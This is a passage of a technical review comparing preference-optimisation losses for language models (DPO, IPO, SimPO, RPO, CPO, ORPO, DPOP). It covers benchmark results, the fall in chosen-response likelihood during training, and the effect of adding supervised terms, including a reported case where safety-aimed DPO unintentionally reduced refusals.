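| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| β-DPO | 45.8% | 4.3 | −4.0 | 0.115 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

(ORPO and DPOP both add a term that supports the chosen response directly.)

Making more comparisons raises the chance that one will look impressive by luck. Li therefore applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, here 19. A variant needs a p-value below 0.0026 to count as different from DPO. Only SimPO meets this threshold, and it performs worse than DPO. The hinge loss and IPO do not differ significantly from DPO.

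For the hinge loss, the two averages are almost identical. The result for IPO is less clear, because a non-significant difference does not show that two losses perform equally. Li's numbers imply a 95% confidence interval for IPO's lead of about −0.2 to 5.4 points, before any correction for multiple comparisons. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was also not significant after correction, so a real lead of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone undetected. Li claims an 80% chance of detecting differences as small as 1 point, but five seeds are too few for that when accuracy varies by more than 2 points between seeds.

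Li also discovered that the training software had been using the same data order whatever seed was set. After fixing this, Li retrained five methods, including DPO and IPO, with three seeds each. DPO scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, while IPO scored 52.5%, 52.2% and 52.0%. The worst IPO run beat the best DPO run by 2.4 points.

The rerun is cleaner evidence than the larger table. Li reports that 12 of the table's 20 variants ended with exactly the same loss on all five seeds, yet accuracy differed between seeds for every variant. This is hard to explain, because the models always output the most likely next token in the test, so identical models should have given identical answers.

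IPO's lead at this size therefore looks real, but its cause is uncertain. DPO might push its margins too far when trained for three epochs on a fairly narrow set of problems. But both losses ran at the same β, so a larger β might have helped DPO as much as switching losses did. Li argues that default settings reflect how people use these methods. That makes the experiment useful to someone who will not tune β, but it can't separate the effect of the loss's shape from that of its scale. Accuracy after each epoch, rather than only final scores, would also have shown whether DPO peaked early and declined or never reached IPO's level.

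### The lead reverses at 7 billion parameters

Li trained some of the methods at other sizes too. The table gives GSM8K accuracy, with the corrected seeds at 1.5 billion parameters.

| Model size | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 34.5% | 26.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 49.1% | 52.2% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion | 83.9% | 81.4% | 85.8% |

IPO's lead at the smallest size was only seven problems out of 1,319. At 7 billion parameters, DPO beat IPO by 33 problems, and SimPO, which uses a sigmoid loss without a reference model, went from last place to first. The ranking of losses on a small model therefore does not reliably predict their ranking on a larger one.

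The reversal at 7 billion parameters is less well supported than the result at 1.5 billion. Li did not rerun the 7-billion-parameter models after fixing the seeds, so extra seeds at that size add little independent information. Li also trained those models with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, but updated all the weights in the smaller models in the table. In a separate test at 3 billion parameters, LoRA made little difference to DPO, but Li did not run IPO at that size.

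Some of DPO's lead came from answer formatting. The accuracies in the table include a correct answer only if it appears in the expected form. With more lenient answer extraction, DPO scored 85.0% and IPO 83.1%, which narrows the gap from 2.5 points to 1.9.

Li estimates that the choice of loss accounts for about 1 point and model size for about 50. The estimate for the loss seems low, since in Li's own results IPO led by 3.2 points in the rerun and SimPO trailed DPO by more than 10. But the size and direction of these differences changed with the model, so no single number describes them well.

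Li's result at 7 billion parameters need not conflict with the 2024 over-optimisation curves, in which IPO did well at 6.9 billion, because the two experiments measured different things. The curves show how far quality fell from its peak as a model drifted, while Li measured accuracy at the end of training. A loss that limits how far the model moves can prevent a decline and still give lower final accuracy, if the model needed to move further to learn the task.

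## Why can preference training make the preferred answer less likely?

The sigmoid, squared and hinge losses depend only on the margin, so the chosen response's probability can fall throughout training while the loss keeps improving. Several research groups reported such falls with DPO in 2024. Their explanations differ, but most also apply to the squared and hinge losses. Whether the fall does any harm depends on which answers become more likely instead.

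### What the margin leaves out

Suppose the reference model gives both responses a log-probability of −100, and training at β = 0.1 lowers the chosen response to −130 and the rejected one to −200. The margin ρ is −30 + 100 = 70, so βρ is 7 and the sigmoid loss drops from 0.693 to about 0.001, close to its minimum of 0. But the model is now about 10 trillion times less likely to write the chosen response.

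The squared loss would be 4,225 here, but only because the margin is far above its target of 5. If the rejected response had dropped to −135 instead of −200, the squared loss would be zero. The hinge loss is zero whenever the rejected response is at −140 or below. So a finite target limits how far apart the two responses move, but it doesn't stop both from becoming much less likely.

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this problem likelihood underdetermination, because adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of both responses leaves the loss unchanged. The paper also points out that once the margin is large, DPO's gradient becomes small and does little to restore the probability of a chosen response that has become less likely.

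An appendix to the IPO paper contains a very small example. There are three possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third, but the dataset only ever compares the first two. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the loss then fixes the ratio between those two probabilities and nothing else. If everyone prefers the first answer and β = 1, the ratio must be exp(0.5), or about 1.65. Both of these models satisfy it:

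| | First answer (preferred) | Second answer | Third answer (never compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 41.5% | 25.2% | 33.3% |
| Model B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 99.0% |

Infinitely many models can achieve the same loss on a preference dataset. IPO guarantees a single solution only if the data cover every answer the reference model can produce. Real training never meets this condition, because a language model gives some probability to every string of tokens and a preference dataset usually has two responses per prompt. Which solution training reaches therefore depends on the starting model and the gradient updates.

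### The missing part of the penalty

Guo and colleagues trace the problem to a step that DPO's derivation makes look harmless. For one labelled pair, their decomposition of the sigmoid loss comes to

log(1 + exp(−βρ)) = −βρ/2 + log cosh(βρ/2) + log 2.

The first term pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, always with the same strength. The second is a regulariser that pulls the margin back towards zero and doesn't depend on which response was preferred. Since it needs no label, it could cover any two answers, including ones that nobody has compared. In the ideal version of the loss, it covers every pair of possible answers, so it penalises making the chosen response less likely relative to some unseen answer. In practice, DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, where it depends on ρ alone.

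Guo and colleagues prove that with the full regulariser, if an optimal model exists, it multiplies the reference model's probability for every unlabelled answer by the same constant. Favoured answers get a larger factor and disfavoured ones a smaller factor. With only one labelled pair, the chosen response must become more likely, because its factor is the largest and the factors must average to 1 under the reference model.

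Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, treats the unlabelled ones as a single "hyper response" whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses. When responses are long, the hyper response's probability is almost exactly 1 under both the trained model and the reference. Comparing a labelled response with the hyper response therefore comes close to penalising any change in the labelled response's log-probability. Guo and colleagues report that PRO reduces the falls in probability and performs about as well as DPO or better.

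### Reference models trained on the chosen responses

Underdetermination means that the chosen response is free to fall, but it doesn't explain why it should fall rather than rise. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that under common practice it has to. They start from an identity:

average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), over answers y from the reference model = −KL(π_ref‖π).

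The average is therefore zero at the start of training, and any change to the model makes it negative. In the earlier example, the reference gives two answers 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%. Their log-ratios are +0.59 and −1.61, which average to −0.51.

The identity applies to answers sampled from the reference model, which engineers often make by fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. If the reference model has learned the distribution of the chosen responses perfectly, they are typical samples from it, so the identity applies to them too. Their average log-ratio then cannot rise above zero, and it must fall below zero if training changes the model's answers at all.

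The identity assumes that the reference fits the distribution of the chosen responses perfectly, but a short round of fine-tuning only approximates that distribution. When the responses come from people or from a different model, and the reference never trained on them, the identity doesn't constrain their average. Even when the identity holds, individual responses can become more likely, as the 90% answer does in the example.

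Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. When they fine-tuned it before DPO, the log-ratios of both the chosen and rejected responses fell while the margin between them grew. When they skipped that step, the chosen log-ratios stayed above zero and the average of the chosen and rejected log-ratios showed little trend. This fits the argument that fine-tuning on the chosen responses causes the fall, but later in 2024 other researchers found the same fall in models that had no initial fine-tuning, so it can't be the only cause.

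### From "No" to "Yes"

A single response of a few hundred tokens has almost no probability. A log-probability of −100 corresponds to a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and moving all of it to another answer would have no visible effect. The important shifts are between groups of similar answers, whose probabilities rise and fall together because they depend on the same model parameters. These shifts are much easier to follow when each answer is a single token.

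Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt with one preferred token and one rejected token. The table shows the preferred token's probability before DPO and after its largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

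| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and another spelling of No |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, and other spellings of No |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |
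| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and other spellings of Sure |

The largest fall was in Llama, where the preferred answer's probability dropped from 0.99 to 0.03. This was harmless because the probability moved to tokens such as lower-case "yes". OLMo's fall from 0.85 to 0.01 was seriously harmful, because a model trained to say "No" rather than "Never" became much more likely to say "Yes". Razin and colleagues found similar results with base models that had not been through the fine-tuning step, and with IPO in place of DPO. Training used one prompt and one-token answers, so neither conflicting examples nor long responses can explain the falls.

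Their explanation is based on the last step of the network. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own list, called its unembedding. A token's score is the inner product of the two lists, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A DPO update moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This raises the score of any token whose unembedding points in that direction, even if the token doesn't appear in the data.

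Here is an invented case with only one dimension, which measures how negative a word is. Let No be 2, Never 3 and Yes −2. The preferred unembedding minus the rejected one is 2 − 3 = −1, so the update makes the hidden embedding less negative in meaning. For a step of size 1, with the unembeddings held fixed:

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 85% | −2 | 23.5% |
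| Never (rejected) | 10% | −3 | 1.0% |
| Yes | 5% | +2 | 75.5% |

No has gained on Never, as the loss requires, and the margin is now 1. But No differs from Never in this example by being less negative, and Yes is the least negative of the three, so it gains the most from the update. If each token had an independent score, the update would raise No's score, lower Never's by the same amount and leave Yes's unchanged, so No would become more likely.

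### Similar pairs

In longer responses the hidden embeddings matter too, because the model produces one for every token. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from them, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen response and H_l the sum along the rejected one. Then

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²,

where the brackets denote the inner product. According to their theory, a higher score means a stronger downward push on the chosen response. The derivation treats every hidden embedding as a free parameter, which a real network's are not, so it needed an empirical check.

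They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took five subsets of 512 pairs from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained on each separately with DPO. The higher a subset's scores, the more the likelihood of its chosen responses fell, though on the lowest-scoring subset it rose. The subsets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. Two other measures of similarity, the edit distance between the texts and the inner product of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict the falls. CHES also predicted them with IPO and on a second dataset.

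In pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product in current models (over 99% of the time for Llama 3 8B on this dataset), so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. CHES therefore depends on length as well as meaning, and Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version to filter data.

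### Lost refusals

The paper's most worrying result comes from an attempt to make two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, safer. Both already refused most unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had each model write two responses to unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. When both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one.

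DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training aimed only to produce refusals, so it involved no trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

On more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. These pairs resemble No against Never, because training the model to avoid one refusal also makes the other less likely. But refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which both responses complied with the request. The damage evidently spreads beyond the responses in the pair, since the chosen responses in those pairs are harmful and likelihood displacement might have been expected to help.

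Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering raised them further. DPO on a separate set of responses, written by a variety of models and labelled by people, made the chosen responses more likely and did not reduce refusals. The successful and unsuccessful runs used the same sigmoid loss, so the choice of pairs looks more important than the choice among losses based on ρ.

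### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, blame the push against the rejected response. When training lowers one token's probability, the gradient lowers that token's score and raises the scores of all the others, each in proportion to its current probability. The favourite gets the biggest rise and the rest can't keep up. For example, suppose a model has four possible next tokens, and one gradient step of size 1 pushes down on the least likely:

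| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 88.7% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% |
| C | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| D (pushed down) | 0.1% | 0.02% |

B and C lost almost half their probability even though the step did not target them. If the chosen response relies on B, it becomes less likely too. Ren and Sutherland prove that this squeezing effect occurs in logistic regression, and they argue that it is worst when the rejected response was already unlikely. Such rejected responses are common when another model or a person wrote the pairs.

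DPO pushes the chosen response up as well as the rejected response down, and the side effects of these two pushes cancel exactly at any position where both responses share the same preceding text. Squeezing therefore can't explain Razin and colleagues' one-token results, which require an explanation based on the tokens' shared geometry. In longer responses, the preceding text differs after the first token that differs, so the side effects no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the combined effect is more complicated than their proof.

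The experiments used 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets, and Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They measured how likely the chosen and rejected responses were during DPO, along with responses the model never trained on, such as paraphrases of both. All of them became less likely. The chosen response's likelihood fell more slowly than that of its paraphrases, because DPO directly pushed up only the chosen response.

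To find what had gained probability, they recorded the probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in each chosen response. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The model would not necessarily write that sequence of tokens, since each was predicted from the preceding part of the chosen response. But the rise shows that the model had come to give its top-ranked tokens much higher probability, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

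The proposed remedy is to make the rejected responses more likely before DPO starts, by fine-tuning on them as well as on the chosen ones. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the ordinary one, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3. By six epochs, these win rates had fallen to 67% and 54%. The squeezing was also weaker, as the theory predicts.

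*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that handle images and also attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely. DPO's weighting does little to limit their effect at the start of training, because every pair begins with a weight of 0.5, however unlikely its rejected answer already is.

A more recent paper, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), warns against using the squeezing effect to explain whole training runs. It splits the DPO gradient into the part that makes chosen responses more likely and the part that makes rejected ones less likely. It then takes the finished model's answers to new prompts and measures, at checkpoints saved during training, whether each part was moving the model towards those answers.

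On prompts like those in training, the upward push accounted for most of the movement towards the model's final answers, and the downward push showed no clear tendency to make new answers the most likely. On prompts from a different dataset, the downward push at first opposed the final answers, acting more like a regulariser, and only later moved the model towards them. Wang and colleagues found this reversal in both a Pythia and a Qwen 3 model, and they suggest that it may even help DPO generalise. Their method tracks movement towards the model's final answers rather than the probability of the chosen response, so their results don't contradict the falls in that probability that Ren and Sutherland measured. The results do make it doubtful that squeezing determines what a DPO-trained model writes.

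### When the fall is harmless

A fall of 30 in the log-probability of a 200-token response averages 0.15 per token, which makes each token about 14% less likely. The model would not have reproduced that response word for word anyway, and if it now expresses the same content differently, or writes something better, nothing of value is lost. The chosen response is only the better of two, and if a weaker model wrote both, it may be appropriate for a capable model to move away from both. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success at general instruction-following that displacement is often harmless there.

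Making the chosen response less likely is riskier when it is one of only a few acceptable answers. Most alternatives to refusing a dangerous request are some form of compliance, and most alternatives to a correct sum are wrong. An open-ended request for advice has many good answers, so probability lost by one has a fair chance of moving to another.

The chosen response's log-probability is easy to record during training, but it isn't enough to tell these cases apart. In the one-token experiments, it fell more when Llama harmlessly switched from "Yes" to "yes" than when OLMo switched from "No" to "Yes". Razin and colleagues could predict which pairs would cause a fall, but they found it hard to say in general which longer responses would become more likely. Finding that out requires sampling new answers from the model and reading them.

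## What does adding a supervised term change?

A supervised term gives training a reason to keep the chosen response likely, which no loss based only on the margin provides. For one pair, the mixed objective is

preference loss − λ log π_θ(y_w|x),

where λ is the weight of the supervised term. The term limits likelihood displacement on the training pairs, but whether it improves the model depends largely on where the chosen responses come from. It helped a great deal in one well-known experiment on maths, where every chosen solution reached the right answer. On general instructions the gains have been small or absent.

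### A push that does not fade

With the sigmoid loss, the gradient of the mixed objective is

−( βσ(−βρ) + λ ) ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) + βσ(−βρ) ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x).

Only the first part, which pushes the chosen response up, contains λ. For β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01:

| Margin ρ | Upward push on chosen | Downward push on rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0000045 |

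At a margin of 100, the preference loss has almost no gradient, so nearly all the remaining gradient comes from the supervised term. With the hinge loss, the preference gradient drops abruptly to zero at a margin of 1/β. The gradient of the squared loss instead reverses once the margin passes its target. At β = 0.1 and a margin of 20, it pushes the chosen response down with a strength of 30, so a supervised term with λ = 0.01 makes no practical difference there.

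Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, recommend the supervised term for this reason. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two responses' probabilities and find that, as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the gradient for the chosen response vanishes while the gradient for the rejected one grows without limit. They conclude that DPO degenerates into suppressing rejected responses. Adding a supervised term leaves a gradient of −λ/π_θ(y_w|x) on the chosen response's probability, which does not vanish. (The paper's formula for the combined loss has a sign error that would push the chosen response down, but the gradient printed after it is correct.)

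The gradient explodes largely because it is taken with respect to probability rather than log-probability. A tiny change in a tiny probability is a large change in its logarithm. In terms of log-probability, DPO pushes the two responses equally hard, and both pushes fade together. An appendix to *3D-Properties* also finds that the gradients on individual tokens have the same scale for both responses. The push on the chosen response does fade, however, and the supervised term replaces it.

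Yan and colleagues illustrate the problem in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appear in the preference data. Over 500 epochs of DPO, the chosen responses first became more likely and then less likely, while the two unseen responses gained probability. They report promising results for the supervised term in this toy model but don't include it in their table of language-model results.

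### A limit on the average fall

The supervised term also limits how far the chosen responses can fall. Suppose training starts from the reference model. Every margin is then zero, so the average mixed loss is

log 2 − λ × average log π_ref(y_w|x).

At the optimum the loss can't be higher than this, because the starting model was itself one of the options. The sigmoid loss can't go below zero, so the most it can contribute to the improvement is log 2, or 0.693. Any increase in the supervised part must fit within that amount:

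average fall in log π(y_w|x) ≤ 0.693/λ.

In the earlier example, the log-probability of the chosen response fell by 30 and that of the rejected one by 100, which lowered the sigmoid loss by 0.692. A supervised term with λ = 0.1 would have added 3, raising the total loss by about 2.3. At the optimum, chosen responses therefore can't fall by 30 on average, although a single one still can if others rise enough to compensate.

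The limit depends on the preference loss at the start of training, which differs greatly between losses. At β = 0.1:

| Preference loss | Value at the start | Limit on average fall, λ = 0.1 | Limit, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.693 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| Hinge, 1 − βρ | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Squared, as in IPO | 25 | 250 | 25 |
| Squared, as in GPO | 1 | 10 | 1 |

IPO needs a λ about 36 times as large as DPO's for the same guarantee. The GPO version of the squared loss, (βρ − 1)², needs a much smaller λ than IPO because it divides out most of that scale. IPO's limit also changes with β because the loss's starting value does, whereas the sigmoid loss starts at 0.693 for every β. These limits are worst cases, so training with IPO may produce a fall much smaller than 250, but the supervised term would not prevent one that large.

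Many implementations divide the supervised term by the number of tokens in the response. The same argument then limits the average fall in log-probability per token to 0.693/λ. With λ = 1, each token's probability can halve on average, and the log-probability of a 200-token response can fall by 139, as much as λ = 0.005 would allow with a summed term. This limit is so weak that any benefit from a per-token term must come from its steady effect on the gradient during training.

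If the reference model has learned the distribution of the chosen responses, the average fall that the bound limits equals KL(π_ref‖π), by the identity that Rafailov and colleagues used to explain why chosen responses become less likely. The supervised term then acts as a penalty on drift from the reference, with KL(π_ref‖π) at most 0.693/λ for a summed term. If the chosen responses come from people or another model, the same term can pull the trained model away from the reference and towards those responses.

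### RPO and the argument from pessimism

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) derives a mixed objective from a theory of over-optimisation. Many reward models can fit the same preference data equally well. A language model trained against just one of them may move towards answers that score well only because nobody has compared them with other answers.

Their remedy is pessimism. They imagine an opponent who chooses the reward model, and look for the language model that does best against

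λ × [ average reward of the model's answers − average reward of the chosen responses − β × KL(π‖π_ref) ] + preference loss of the reward model.

The opponent minimizes this total by choosing a reward model that fits the recorded preferences reasonably well but scores the language model's own answers as low as possible compared with the chosen ones.

For any fixed reward, the best language model is the one from the original DPO derivation, and its average reward minus the KL penalty equals β log Z(x). The reward of a chosen response is β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) + β log Z(x). When we subtract one from the other, log Z(x) cancels and leaves −β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ). The reference model is fixed, so the opponent's problem becomes

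RPO loss = DPO loss − λβ log π_θ(y_w|x).

The supervised term was already a common practical fix, and this derivation gives a theoretical reason for it. The derivation requires swapping the order in which the model and the opponent choose, which the paper justifies under technical assumptions. The term's effective weight is λβ, so a published λ for RPO is comparable with the weight in another mixed objective only after it is multiplied by β.

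RPO scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 in experiments with two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models. These scores show that the finished models were better, but they are weaker evidence for the theory, which predicts that quality should fall less as a model drifts. Testing that prediction would require curves of quality against KL divergence, like those for DPO, IPO and the hinge loss.

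### Maths solutions and Llama 3

The clearest positive result comes from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). In each round, the model writes many worked solutions to each training problem. A solution that reaches the correct answer becomes a chosen response and one that doesn't becomes a rejected response. The model then trains on

DPO loss − λ log π_θ(y_w|x) / |y_w|,

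where |y_w| is the number of tokens, and the improved model writes the solutions for the next round.

Four rounds of training with DPO plus a supervised term raised the GSM8K accuracy of Llama 2 70B Chat from 55.6% to 81.6%. After one round, accuracy was 73.1% with the supervised term and 61.8% without it. The chosen solutions became more likely with the term and less likely without it. Supervised training alone on correct solutions reached about 65%, so imitation doesn't explain the whole gain.

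The supervised term suits this setting unusually well. The chosen responses reach the right answer, and the model wrote them itself, so it can copy them without adopting someone else's style. Likelihood displacement is also riskier on maths than on open-ended requests.

Meta used a similar term for general post-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes running DPO with β = 0.1 and adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses with a weight of 0.2. Meta found that the added loss helped preserve the desired format and stopped the chosen responses from becoming less likely, but the paper includes no ablation showing how much the term contributed.

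### Dropping the reference model

In some designs, the supervised term replaces the reference model as the means of keeping training stable. SLiC-HF (2023), for example, adds −λ log π_θ(y|x) to its ranking loss, where y is either the chosen response or another target answer. When y is the chosen response, this term keeps raising its probability after the ranking loss reaches zero.

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which Xu, Sharaf and colleagues introduced for machine translation in 2024, keeps DPO's sigmoid:

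CPO loss = −log σ( β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) ) − log π_θ(y_w|x).

Their 13-billion-parameter translation model matched or beat GPT-4 and the winners of the WMT competitions on several test sets. In translation, too, a good chosen response is worth imitating closely.

ORPO, from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), goes further and combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. Its main loss is the ordinary supervised one, to which it adds a smaller preference term:

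ORPO loss = −log P_w − λ log σ( log( P_w/(1 − P_w) ) − log( P_l/(1 − P_l) ) ).

Here P_w and P_l are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the two responses. The weight λ multiplies the preference term instead of the supervised term, which is the one usually weighted, so a smaller λ makes ORPO more like supervised fine-tuning. A Mistral 7B model trained with ORPO scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.32 on MT-Bench, which the researchers describe as better than some larger models.

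More recent comparisons are less favourable to the older designs. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on general instructions. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning to the "base" models before preference training, while the "instruct" models came already tuned by their developers.

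| Method | Supervised term? | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | yes | 11.6% | 32.4% | 19.8% | 36.7% |
| CPO | yes | 13.1% | 34.9% | 22.3% | 38.1% |
| DPO | no | 22.6% | 35.1% | 24.3% | 40.9% |
| SimPO | no | 27.3% | 38.4% | 30.7% | 46.0% |

SimPO scored highest in every column with neither a reference model nor a supervised term, so a supervised term is not necessary for training without a reference model. The low scores of SLiC-HF and CPO can't be attributed to their supervised terms, because the methods also differ in how they treat length and how large a gap they require. Without the length adjustment, CPO had a higher win rate than DPO in two of the four settings (39.9% against 31.4% on Mistral instruct, and 24.6% against 21.9% on Llama 3 base).

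### Penalising only a fall

An ordinary supervised term keeps pushing even when the chosen response has become much more likely than it was at the start. DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), acts only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model:

DPOP loss = −log σ( βρ − βλ × max( 0, log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_θ(y_w|x) ) ) ).

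The researchers were particularly concerned with pairs that differ by only a few tokens, such as two maths solutions with one changed step.

Because the penalty is inside the sigmoid, it limits the chosen response's fall only relative to the rejected response's. If the chosen response falls by f and the rejected one by g, the expression inside the sigmoid is β(g − (1 + λ)f), so the loss is lower than at the start whenever g exceeds (1 + λ)f. With λ = 5, the loss still improves when the chosen response falls by 10, provided the rejected one falls by more than 60. The penalty's gradient also fades as the sigmoid approaches 1, unlike that of a separate supervised term.

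Pal and colleagues used DPOP to train Smaug-72B, the first open model to average more than 80% on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. That result doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. DPOP's lead over DPO was not statistically significant after correction in Li's more controlled comparison.

Yan and colleagues' Flex-DPO is closely related, although they present it as a way of slowing the fall of rejected responses. It uses one temperature, β⁺, for the chosen response and a smaller one, β⁻, for the rejected response. The expression inside the sigmoid can be rearranged as

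β⁻ρ + (β⁺ − β⁻) × log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ).

Flex-DPO is ordinary DPO with a supervised term inside the sigmoid. With β⁺ fixed at 0.1, the quality of generated poems peaked at a β⁻ of about 0.08 and declined below that. Yan and colleagues suspect that a very small β⁻ makes training too much like supervised fine-tuning. On maths, 30.1% of Flex-DPO's answers received full marks, compared with 29.9% for DPO, a difference of four problems out of 2,000.

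### Do the two gradients conflict?

One objection to the mixed objective is that its two parts pull the model in different directions. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive a formula that helps to show when this happens. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. One small DPO step on a pair changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

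‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩.

The first part is the benefit of pushing the chosen response up. The second is the side effect of pushing the rejected response down, which is large when both responses depend on the same parameters. The chosen response becomes less likely when the side effect exceeds the benefit. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this can happen only if g_l is longer than g_w. Jian and colleagues tracked the benefit minus the side effect in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The difference was positive at first and later negative, and the chosen response's probability rose and then fell accordingly.

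The supervised term moves the parameters along g_w, the gradient of the chosen response's log-likelihood. DPO moves them along g_w − g_l, where g_l is the same gradient for the rejected response. The inner product of these two directions, ‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩, also determines whether a small DPO step raises or lowers the likelihood of the chosen response. The two losses therefore conflict on a pair exactly when DPO would make the chosen response less likely. Removing every conflict would defeat the purpose of the supervised term, which is to counteract that drop in likelihood.

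The conflict does have a cost, because a supervised step on such a pair also narrows the margin. With both losses, the chosen response becomes more likely when

⟨g_w, g_l⟩ / ‖g_w‖² < 1 + λ / ( βσ(−βρ) ).

At the start of training with β = 0.1, a summed term with λ = 0.05 raises the right-hand side from 1 to 2. At a margin of 20, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so the supervised term has more relative influence as the preference gradient shrinks. This calculation covers one pair and one small step. In a real run, updates from other pairs also change the probability of the chosen response.

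In *LOOKALIKE*, Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding the conflict by alternating between supervised training and DPO, either every batch or every epoch. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write distractors, the wrong options in multiple-choice maths questions, along with descriptions of the student errors that lead to them. The training data came from 1,434 questions with teacher-written error descriptions, and they used five-fold cross-validation.

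In the table, "model's pairs" use the model's own mistakes as rejected responses, and "human pairs" use mismatched answers from the dataset. The distractor scores measure exact matches with the dataset, while GPT-4o mini judged the error descriptions.

| Added to DPO | Distractors, model's pairs | Errors, model's pairs | Distractors, human pairs | Errors, human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.0% | 49.3% | 47.7% | 54.0% |
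| DPOP penalty | 49.4% | 49.4% | 47.8% | 52.7% |
| RPO's supervised term | 49.6% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 52.4% |
| Alternating batches | 50.8% | 57.2% | 49.7% | 55.7% |
| Alternating epochs | 51.6% | 56.6% | 51.4% | 57.0% |

Alternating worked best in every column, but this is weak evidence about conflicting gradients, which Parikh and colleagues did not measure. The alternating runs also had much more supervised training than RPO. Parikh and colleagues set RPO's λ to 0.005 and β to 0.5, which by their formula gives the supervised term a weight of 0.0025. At the start of training, that term pushed up the chosen response's probability about 1% as hard as DPO did. In the alternating runs, supervised batches or epochs had full weight and the same learning rate as the DPO ones.

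When steps are small, taking one step on each loss in turn has nearly the same effect as taking one step on their sum, so alternating batches should leave most of any conflict between the losses in place. Alternating whole epochs could behave differently, since the model moves much further between switches. A fairer test would use the joint objective with λ near 1.

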